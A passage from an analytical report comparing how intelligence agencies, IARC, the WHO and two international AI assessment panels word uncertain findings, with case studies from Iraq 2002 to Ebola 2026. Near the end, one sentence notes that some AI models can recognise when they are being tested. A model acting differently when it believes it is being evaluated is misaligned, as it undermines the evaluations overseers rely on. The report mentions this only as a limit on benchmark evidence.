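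The Senate committee considered it reasonable for the agencies to think that Iraq had kept weapons from before 1991, but found that by writing "has", they presented this as something they knew. It also found that "vigorously trying" overstated the evidence on uranium, and that the Air Force's dissent reflected the intelligence on drones better than the main text did.

Defined probability terms would have solved only part of this. If the estimate had said "Iraq very likely has chemical weapons", Congress would have known there was some chance it did not. But analysts who had stopped taking that chance seriously might well have written "almost certainly", leaving readers hardly better off. The dissents were closer to the truth than the majority on the tubes, the uranium and the drones. But recording dissent cannot reveal a mistake that every agency makes, and the key judgements contain no dissent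 from the statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### Directive 203

Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviews of how well the agencies express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has since received technical amendments on matters such as training. ODNI's archived list of *Intelligence Community Directives* carries a notice that all such policies are under review.

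Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from one of two equivalent sets of terms.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

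Wintle and colleagues tested these bands on readers. Unlike the IPCC's, the bands meet at their edges without overlapping, so an analyst who writes "likely" also claims that the probability is no higher than 80%.

The two systems also define the same words differently. An 85% chance is "very likely" on ODNI's scale but only "likely" on the IPCC's. ODNI's scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance. An AI panel whose members come from both traditions would have to choose one scale and print it in its report.

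Analysts may also state their confidence, based on factors such as the quality of their sources and how well they understand the topic. Unlike the IPCC's guidance, Directive 203 forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence. Staff at the National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, trace this rule to complaints from senior officials who found the combined sentences confusing. They give an invented example of correct usage: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because..." They consider it nonsensical to follow "almost certainly" with "low confidence", much as the IPCC expects high confidence behind a precise probability.

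Even with the sentences separated, the paper found that agencies still disagreed about what determines a confidence level. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products. The directive never defines high, moderate or low confidence, so it doesn't settle how much evidence an analyst needs before claiming high confidence, which was the question that mattered in 2002. The paper suggested that the agencies might replace confidence levels altogether, as Mach and colleagues had proposed for the IPCC.

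### Dissenting instead of negotiating

In Kent's time, an estimate formally belonged to the director of central intelligence, so the heads of the agencies could not delay it the way an IPCC delegation can delay a summary. Agency heads who failed to persuade the director could put their own view in a footnote. This let the main text stay definite while showing readers who disagreed and why.

Recorded dissent lets an agency specify what it rejects. In 2002 the Energy Department accepted the conclusion about Iraq's nuclear programme but rejected one of the main pieces of evidence for it. Similarly, a member of an AI panel could agree that progress has accelerated while rejecting one of the benchmarks used to support that finding.

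Recording dissent works better for agencies than it probably would for governments. The agencies serve one president and write mostly in secret, whereas IPCC delegations avoid being named as dissenters. The practice also needs rules about where dissents appear. Under Directive 203, analysts should bring significant differences between agencies "to the attention of customers", but ODNI does not specify where the dissent must appear or require a public summary to mention it, so a dissent on page 84 might still meet the standard.

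Finally, analysts will record dissent only if they feel safe doing so. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that American analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence protects their jobs. The National Intelligence Council also has staffing trouble, and Intelligence Online reports in *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) that the CIA has been reluctant to lend it analysts. If analysts are afraid to dissent, an estimate without footnotes may mean either that the agencies agree or that nobody wanted to object.

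### Whether analysts' probabilities match outcomes

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit had made over about six years. Barnes had headed the unit. Its analysts attached numbers to their probability words. In one forecast that Mandel quotes in *Policy Options*, they judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

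The forasts were well calibrated. According to Policy Options, events that analysts gave a 75% chance happened about 75% of the time. The analysts were also good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions. The analysts erred mostly by being too cautious, giving probabilities too close to 50%.

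In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes tested whether the unit had done well by sticking to easy questions. They could translate the wording of 2,013 of the study's 3,622 forecasts into numbers, and these were again very well calibrated but too cautious. The ease of the topics did not explain the result, and the most authoritative judgements were as accurate as the rest.

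Excess caution by analysts can mislead readers, who add their own. If analysts use "likely" to mean 70% for events that happen 80% of the time, and readers take the word to mean 65%, the readers' estimate is 15 percentage points too low. Printing the number next to the word corrects only the 5 points that come from the readers' interpretation.

Neither study covers American estimates, and a good average is weak evidence that any single important judgement is right. The 2002 judgements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all relied on the presumption that Iraq was hiding its programmes, so they failed together. An AI panel whose findings all depended on the same few companies' data would run a similar risk, however well calibrated its members had been on other questions.

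## Yes-or-no findings at the World Health Organization

Two procedures connected with the WHO assign a subject to a named class, whereas the IPCC and the intelligence agencies mostly grade how sure they are. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies things by whether they can cause cancer. The WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. Governments do not negotiate the text line by line in either case.

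### How IARC classifies

IARC brings a working group of scientists to Lyon to review the published research on an "agent", which can be a chemical, a food, an occupation or a habit. Members do not represent their employers or countries. Observers, including some from industry, may attend but take no part in the evaluation.

The group grades three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence about how the agent might turn cells cancerous. It then uses the rules in the IARC (2019) preamble to convert those grades into a class.

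| Group | Label | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | None of those three |

The IPCC has no formula for turning grades of evidence and agreement into a confidence level, but IARC's rules for combining grades of evidence into an overall classification are close to one. Most of the judgement at IARC therefore goes into grading each kind of evidence. "Limited" evidence in people, for example, means the agent is a credible cause of the extra cancers, but IARC's working group cannot rule out chance or some other difference between the people compared. The group aims for consensus, by which IARC means broad agreement, not necessarily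 unanimity.

IARC calls an agent a cancer *hazard* if it can cause cancer at all. The classes rank the strength of the evidence for a hazard, not the *risk*, which is how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure. An agent that causes one extra cancer in a million people belongs in Group 1 if the evidence that it causes cancer is strong enough.

IARC also specifies that "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. American intelligence analysts use "probable" for a chance of 55–80%, but "probably carcinogenic" does not mean that an agent has that chance of being a carcinogen, or that someone exposed to it has that chance of getting cancer.

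IARC also cannot declare anything safe. It had a Group 4 for agents that were probably not carcinogenic, but abolished it in 2019 after placing only one chemical there. The most favorable classification is now "not classifiable", which also covers agents that hardly anyone has studied.

### Processed meat in 2015

In October 2015, 22 scientists from ten countries evaluated red meat and processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages. Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues (2015) summarised the results in *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat*. Of 18 long-term studies with data on processed meat, 12 found more bowel cancer among people who ate more of it. A majority of the group judged this sufficient evidence, so processed meat was placed in Group 1. For red meat, half of 14 studies found such a link, and some of the higher-quality studies found no clear link. The group judged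 this evidence limited but placed red meat in Group 2A because the mechanistic evidence was strong.

In a pooled analysis of ten studies, each 50 grams of processed meat eaten per day (a few slices of ham) raised the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 28%. For red meat, the increase was 17% per 100 grams eaten daily.

These percentages are relative to a person's existing risk. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get bowel cancer in their lifetime. If another 1,000 people, otherwise the same, ate 50 grams every day, about 59 would get it. By comparison, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 15 or more.

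Tobacco is also in Group 1, and many news reports made the connection. The Guardian's headline was that processed meats "rank alongside smoking" as causes of cancer. This was true of the strength of the evidence, but most readers would take "rank" to refer to the danger. In questions and answers published with the finding, IARC cited estimates of how many cancer deaths each cause was responsible for worldwide every year:

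- tobacco, about 1 million
- alcohol, 600,000
- air pollution, more than 200,000
- diets high in processed meat, about 34,000

The same document put the number of deaths from diets high in red meat at up to 50,000, if red meat does cause cancer. Red meat, though in the lower class, might therefore be killing more people than the food in the higher class.

IARC's press release, which the cancer organisation UICC reprinted as *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015), included the 18% figure and an IARC official's statement that the risk to an individual was small. The coverage still focused on the class, because it is easier to understand that processed meat is on the same list as cigarettes than to interpret an 18% increase in risk.

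Other organisations then had to correct the impression. Tim Key, an epidemiologist speaking for Cancer Research UK (2015), supported IARC's decision but said that people didn't need to give up red and processed meat, though those who ate a lot might think about cutting down. The European Food Information Council (EUFIC) pointed out in *Red and processed meats and the risks of cancer* that dietary guidelines already recommended eating less of both and did not need to change.

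The meat industry, which had sent an observer to the meeting, objected to the finding itself. TABLE, a research platform on food, quotes an industry response that cancer is "a complex disease not caused by single foods". This does not rebut the finding, because IARC had never said that processed meat was the only cause of anyone's cancer.

The categorical finding attracted more attention than years of dietary advice to cut down on bacon, and probably more than a graded sentence such as "processed meat very likely causes a small increase in bowel cancer" would have. Regulators can also use a class directly, as California does when it relies partly on IARC's classifications to decide which chemicals must carry a cancer warning. But the public mistook the strength of the evidence for the size of the danger, and the label didn't show that part of the working group had not joined the majority.

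In 2019 IARC replaced "carcinogenic risks" with "carcinogenic hazards" in the title of its series of evaluations. The new title is more accurate, but it helps only readers who already know the difference between the two words.

### Aspartame in 2023

*Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC and JECFA, 14 July 2023) is a press release that reported two expert bodies' findings on aspartame, a sweetener in diet drinks. IARC placed aspartame in Group 2B because of limited evidence of cancer in people, mainly a type of liver cancer. JECFA, a committee that the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run jointly to assess food additives, kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

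Under JECFA's limit, an adult weighing 70 kilograms can consume 2,800 milligrams of aspartame a day. A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so that adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

The two findings are compatible, because a substance can be a possible cause of cancer and still pose no appreciable risk in the amounts people consume. The bodies differed somewhat in tone, since JECFA was not convinced by the evidence of a link to cancer in people, while IARC thought it good enough for its second-lowest class.

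Publishing the two findings together gave the public an official statement of how much is too much, as prominent as the classification itself, which the processed meat finding had lacked. But Reuters had reported IARC's classification two weeks earlier, so the public had heard the alarming finding well before the reassuring one. JECFA could not do the same for most of the agents that IARC classifies, because they are not food additives.

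In 2023 the sweetener industry's trade association complained that Group 2B takes no account of intake and could confuse consumers. According to Ingredients Network, a trade publication, the association added that the group also contains kimchi and other pickled vegetables. That comparison made aspartame look safer, whereas journalists in 2015 had made bacon look more dangerous by comparing it with tobacco. Both comparisons wrongly treat the class as a measure of danger.

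If a body announced that AI progress was "accelerating" without saying how large the change was, people could likewise compare it with any other acceleration they had heard of, alarming or trivial.

### Who declares an international health emergency

IARC's classes have no direct legal force, but a declaration under the International Health Regulations does. The regulations are a treaty that binds almost every country. They define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

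An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on whether an event fits this definition. The Director-General decides, and must also consider information from the affected countries, the scientific evidence and the risk of spread. After a declaration he issues temporary recommendations to governments, on matters such as surveillance, vaccination and travel. Governments don't have to follow them, but those that go much further, for example by banning travel, have to give the WHO their reasons.

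The definition sets no threshold in cases or deaths for an "extraordinary" event, and it does not specify how probable the need for a joint response must be to satisfy "may require." Two experts who agreed on every fact about an outbreak could therefore disagree about whether it was an emergency.

### January 2020

The committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. Its members had "divergent views", and the committee advised that the outbreak was not yet an international emergency but that it should reconvene within days. It met again the next day, when China had confirmed 557 cases. According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), several members still thought it too early for a declaration, given its "restrictive and binary nature". The committee asked WHO to consider a more nuanced system with an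 intermediate level of alert.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, followed the advice. In the press conference transcribed by Rev (2020), he called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one. He also said that the WHO rated the risk as very high in China and high both regionally and globally. The official answer to the yes-or-no question was therefore no even though the WHO already rated the global risk as high, so a health minister who heard only that answer would have had little reason to hurry.

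The committee met again on 30 January. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost fourteen times as many as a week earlier, and WHO (2020) counted 83 more in 18 other countries. The virus had spread from person to person in three of those countries. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak met the definition, and Tedros declared an emergency that day.

The yes-or-no form delayed the declaration by about a week. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the definition by 22 January. But it also found that most governments did little in February, after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have made much difference. Many acted only in March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time, but governments seem to have responded to it more than to the formal declaration.

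### Mpox in July 2022

Mpox, a viral disease then called monkeypox, had long caused outbreaks in Central and West Africa. In 2022 it began to spread in Europe and the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men. When the committee met on 23 June, WHO had received reports of 3,040 cases from 47 countries (WHO 2022). Members had differing views but resolved by consensus that the outbreak was not an international emergency, and Tedros accepted their advice.

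When the committee met again on 21 July, the number of cases had risen about fivefold, and its members could no longer reach a consensus. At the press conference on 23 July, Tedros said that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one, but he declared an emergency anyway. This was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's endorsement, according to the news report reprinted in EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022).

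The committee's report, which WHO published the same day, gave the reasons on both sides. Members in favour thought that the outbreak met every part of the definition and that cases were still rising. Members against noted that WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed since June and that the disease was seldom severe. They also feared that a declaration would stigmatise the men most affected.

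That last objection is about the effects of making a declaration, not about whether the outbreak fits the definition. Experts who advise on a finding will tend to consider its consequences. The published reasons show, at least in part, how much those consequences mattered, which a bare vote of nine to six would not have shown. The reasons serve much the same purpose as a dissent in an intelligence estimate, and the WHO put them in the report on the decision rather than in an annex.

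Because the decision belonged to one person, a divided committee could not prevent the declaration. In an IPCC plenary, nine objections would have been more than enough to block a sentence. However, this arrangement makes the declaration depend heavily on a single official's judgement. Tedros limited this problem by disclosing the vote and explaining why he had gone against the majority, though the regulations leave little room to challenge him.

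The WHO ended the first mpox emergency on 11 May 2023, and no emergency declaration was in effect until it declared a second on 14 August 2024, after a new variant had spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports criticism from Els Torreele, who reviewed these events for the same independent panel. During the first emergency, wealthy countries rolled out vaccines, but the Congo, where the outbreak was centred, had none. In 2023 there were signs there that cases were rising and the virus was spreading in new ways, "but nobody was really listening until August 2024".

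The second declaration mobilised resources, so the yes-or-no form had a benefit. But Torreele and Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, argue that by the time anyone can declare an emergency, it is too late for many people. Part of their complaint is about neglect, which different wording would not fix. The rest applies to any alarm with a single threshold, because a country whose outbreak is worsening but still just below the threshold gets no official signal.

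### A second level, above the first

In June 2024 the WHO's member states agreed to amend the regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* add a higher class, the *pandemic emergency*. This is an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

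1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding those countries' capacity to treat people, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

Think Global Health, a publication on health policy, links the new class to COVID-19, when the regulations did not define "pandemic." The amendment gives legal meaning to the word, which governments had responded to in March 2020.

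The 2020 committee asked for a level of alert below an emergency declaration, for an outbreak that was serious but did not yet qualify as an emergency. The United States proposed an intermediate alert during the negotiations, but the adopted text doesn't include one. If the situation of 22 January 2020 happened again, the committee would still have to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing.

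Three of the four conditions depend on the phrase "high risk", which the definition does not quantify. One official might take it to mean a 30% chance and another 70%, much as Kent's colleagues interpreted "serious possibility" in very different ways. The member states asked the Director-General to develop a method of risk assessment for these decisions, which could eventually settle what the phrase means.

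The first test of the new class came in May 2026, with an outbreak of Ebola in the Congo and Uganda. It involved the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May Tedros declared an international emergency, but not a pandemic emergency. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries but had not yet convened the committee. WHO (2026) says an emergency had never before been declared in that order. The committee met two days later and agreed with him on both points.

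WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the older definition part by part. The event was extraordinary because, among other things, 8 of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. It had already spread to Uganda, and the response needed international coordination. The statement gives no reason for its finding that the outbreak did not meet the conditions for a pandemic emergency. It probably failed the first condition, since only two countries had confirmed cases.

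The WHO corrected the statement on the day it appeared. The first version had listed a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congo's capital, but a confirmatory test came back negative. The classification did not change because the other evidence was enough to support it. A categorical declaration that depends on many observations is less fragile than it looks, because it can still hold if one of them is wrong.

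The declaration had practical effects within days. Tedros released a further $3.4 million from an emergency fund, and the committee drew up recommendations. The declaration also risked causing overreaction. The WHO told other countries not to close their borders or restrict trade, saying such measures are usually "implemented out of fear" and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

Tedros also reported that the WHO rated the risk as high in the affected countries and their region but low globally. Together with the earlier cases, this shows how far a yes-or-no finding can diverge from a graded assessment.

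| Date | Outbreak | Global risk, as rated by the WHO | International emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2020 | Coronavirus | High | No |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | Moderate | Yes |
| 17–20 May 2026 | Ebola | Low | Yes |

These decisions may be consistent. The legal definition depends on whether a disease is crossing borders and may need a joint response, so an outbreak can meet it while posing little danger to most of the world. But anyone who treated the declaration as a measure of global danger would have ranked the coronavirus below the other two.

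The Ebola emergency also shows how widely severity can vary within one class. There were ten confirmed cases when Tedros declared it. He kept the same classification in August, when WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) again ruled out a pandemic emergency. By 17 November the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the next day he determined that the outbreak was still an international emergency. Because the official class had not changed, governments had to look at the case counts and risk ratings to see how much worse the outbreak had become.

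## Two international assessments of AI without a calibrated vocabulary

Two international groups already publish assessments of AI. Both express uncertainty in ordinary prose, without a scale like the IPCC's, and neither needs governments to approve its wording. The older assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The newer one comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose preliminary report describes the acceleration of AI in three different ways.

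### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The UK government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides operational support. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people.

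Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a complete draft to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate" and had "full discretion" over the content. Saudi Arabia, whose delegates questioned many sentences of the IPCC's 2021 summary, also has a nominee on this panel, but neither that nominee nor a company can delay a sentence.

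Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, but according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent his views, those of any individual writer or adviser, or those of the governments that supported it. This precaution is reasonable for a document with over 100 contributors, though it makes a word like "likely" harder to interpret, because the reader needs to know whose judgement it expresses. In an IPCC report, it is the judgement of the chapter's authors, who must explain it in a traceable account. In Bengio's report, a reader can't tell whether "likely" reflects a discussion among the whole team or one writer's choice of word.

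### "Likely" and "plausible"

The opening pages explain the report's scope, contributors and review process, but they contain no table of probability terms or confidence levels. The authors still use words from such tables. These are some of the things that Bengio and colleagues call "likely":

| Statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | Estimate of a present quantity |
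| GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 | Guess about a fact the company knows |
| AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | Forecast |
| Safety measures will fail to prevent some AI-related incidents | Forecast that is close to certain |

Incidents were already happening, so the last statement was almost certain to prove true. A reader using the American intelligence scale would take it to mean a 55–80% chance, which is far too low. That range might suit the forecast about automation, but nothing in the text indicates whether it does.

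The report uses weaker words for the pace of progress. It states that many aspects of how AI will develop "remain deeply uncertain". Its executive summary calls it "plausible" that, by 2030, progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Four OECD scenarios cover the same range, from stagnation to acceleration. The report adds that there is "little expert consensus" on which course is most likely.

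"Plausible" rules out none of these futures. A government learns that it should prepare for each of them, but not how to divide its money among them. The authors may intend no more than that. If so, they use "plausible" as Sherman Kent used "possible", and "little expert consensus" is everyday English for what the IPCC would grade as "low agreement".

The authors also distinguish the kinds of evidence behind different risks. Harms from AI-generated media, for instance, have "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Each section describes the gaps in its evidence, so someone who reads a whole section can judge roughly how well founded its findings are. A newspaper reader who sees only one sentence can't do this, because the sentence includes no confidence rating.

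Some of the forecasts are conditional. The authors write that if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, AI systems "will" by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take human engineers several days. The word "will" sounds certain, but the forecast depends on that rate continuing, and the authors give no probability that it will. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the same condition but expected AI agents to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon".

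### Probabilities borrowed from forecasters

The second edition contains a few probabilities taken from surveys. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. In scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%.

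Bengio and colleagues introduce these figures by saying that experts disagree about whether automated research could dramatically accelerate AI progress in the coming decade. The typical member of either group thought this improbable, at least within the next few years. On the IPCC's scale, the specialists' answer is "unlikely" and the superforecasters' is "very unlikely". A reader who saw only the statement that experts disagree might suppose that about half of them expected the acceleration. The executive summary gives neither number, so its readers learn only that a dramatic acceleration is "plausible".

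The figures are limited because medians do not show the spread of opinion within each group and the forecasters answered before the faster progress of 2026.

Numbers also let readers discover that a forecast was wrong. Experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 88% on the test's first three tiers. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but AI clearly improved faster than the experts had expected.

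In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues write that experts forecast "major progress" in problem-solving by 2027–2028. That statement would have looked equally correct if the top score had been 60%. One surprise is a reason to wonder whether the forecasters' figures of 20% and 8% were too low, but it does not show that the forecasters are badly calibrated.

### Earlier editions and the American refusal

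The UK government published an interim report before the first full edition appeared in January 2025. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) reports that 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations contributed to that edition. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second edition leaves these subjects to others and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems.

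AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, so the team issued two shorter updates in late 2025. The first covered capabilities, and the second, Bengio (2025), *Second Key Update*, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The government nominees' role in the second was again limited to technical feedback.

The forecasts and the OECD scenarios are new in the second edition. Bengio's foreword presents them as a way to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes "despite the uncertainty involved". The series is therefore moving towards numbers, but the foreword mentions no plan to define the confidence terms used alongside them.

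The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio confirmed that the country had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content or been withdrawing from international agreements in general, as it did that January with the Paris climate agreement and the WHO.

Because the writing team had full discretion over the report, the American refusal to sign it could not block publication or alter the findings, whereas an American objection in an IPCC plenary could have removed sentences. But the team could not commit governments to its findings, and the US government did not sign even though most of the leading AI developers are American.

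### The UN panel's mandate and members

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel may also issue briefs on particular subjects whenever it considers them necessary, so it could publish one on the pace of AI progress without asking permission.

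Under the resolution, its task is to analyse existing research, and it has no right to demand data from companies. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest.

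The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the text, and the United Nations states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. Governments cannot change the text, but they can decide at a review due in 2027 whether the panel should continue, and its members may well bear that in mind when they write.

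The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so Bengio leads both assessments. Two other members of the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel also cites that report repeatedly. Agreement between the two reports should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

### "Broad, but not unilateral"

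The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members then affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous".

Even with the right word, the sentence would tell readers little about any particular finding. It would be true whether 39 members accepted the report in full or 15 of them had serious doubts about it. It also applies to the document as a whole, so a reader cannot tell which findings everyone accepted and which several members opposed.

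Readers learned more from the vote and the reasons that the WHO disclosed on mpox, and from the named dissents in American intelligence estimates.

The panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". It documents disputes among outside researchers, such as those over the economic effects of AI, but not disputes among its own members. A short note of dissent would have been particularly useful on acceleration, where the panel seems undecided.

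### Three wordings of one claim

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returns to the pace of progress several times. These three passages make what looks like the same claim:

| Place in the report | Wording | Evidence cited there | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Progress is "rapid, and in some areas accelerating" | None | AI is certainly accelerating, but only in some areas |
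| Section 1 | Measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities" | METR's study of software tasks | AI in general is certainly accelerating |
| Section 3.1 | Improvement "is potentially accelerating" | Epoch AI's comparison and METR's later figures | AI may be accelerating |

Suppose three officials in one ministry each read a different passage. The first reports that some capabilities, which the summary does not name, are improving faster than before. The second reports that measurements have shown AI as a whole to be improving faster. The third reports that progress may be accelerating. If the third official takes "potentially" to mean about 37% likely, which is roughly how people understand "possible", they will think acceleration less likely than not.

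The chart below the sentence may also puzzle the third official, because its heading states as fact that the capabilities of the leading models have improved "nearly twice as fast since April 2024".

The passages can both be true if AI is speeding up on software tasks, which METR measured, while the evidence for AI as a whole is weaker. In that case the executive summary is about right. But the sentence in section 1 refers to "AI capabilities" without restriction, and readers have to look up the reference to learn that the study was about software.

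Part of the trouble is that the UN panel does not specify what it means by "accelerating". Bengio and colleagues cite the same METR study for a steady trend, in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. Under such a trend, the length goes from 30 minutes to one hour, then to two and four hours, so each doubling adds more minutes than the last. This growth is accelerating if one counts minutes, but steady if one counts doublings, unless the doublings start to come sooner.

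"Potentially accelerating" fits its sources better than "show" does, because Epoch AI had found no acceleration in one of its four measures. It is also the wording least likely to reach the public. Dickinson (2026) wrote in *AI explained*, on the UN's own news site, that AI's capabilities "are accelerating" and presented this as part of the panel's conclusion. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) also opens by presenting AI's acceleration as an established fact. Both articles repeat the stronger claim, which appears in section 1 of the report.

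Which wording people read also depends on their language. The webpage for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. People who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish will therefore see "in some areas accelerating" but neither of the other two wordings. The translators also had no definitions or numbers to work from.

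The IPCC's traceable accounts and line-by-line approval would probably have exposed the mismatch, but a panel can catch such a mismatch without government approval. One editor with a list of the main findings could check that each is stated equally strongly wherever it appears.

### What the panel cannot yet conclude

Near the end of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives seven examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

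- whether AI's help with individual tasks will make whole economies more productive
- how AI will affect jobs
- how much it helps people outside governments to make biological or chemical weapons
- its use of energy, water and minerals
- the full effects of its global supply chain
- whether existing rules and other governance measures work in practice
- its long-term effects on individuals and societies

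IPCC authors rarely admit so much ignorance in their summaries, partly because they expect governments to challenge such admissions. The UN panel had no approval session, and it listed what it did not know under a separate heading.

The entries are hard to rank, though. Scientists "cannot yet say with confidence" what will happen to productivity. The risk of deliberately created pandemics is "poorly understood", the evidence on governance is "thin", and the evidence on human flourishing is "still emerging". Under the IPCC's scheme these might all be "limited evidence", or they might fall into different grades, which would matter to a government deciding which research to fund.

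The list does not include the pace of AI progress. The panel calls its entries examples, so it may still consider the question open, but a reader could easily conclude that it doesn't. Elsewhere the panel gives good reasons to keep the question open. It describes AI as advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure it. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, they score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, and some can recognise when they are being tested. Evidence with these weaknesses may still point to acceleration, but "show" is a strong verb to use for it.

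António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke at the launch as though little doubt remained. He said "We can no longer say we did not know" and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). The panel makes no policy recommendations and had left governments to judge how much certainty they need before acting. Guterres made that judgement himself, though he may be right that governments already know enough to act.

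### The case for plain prose

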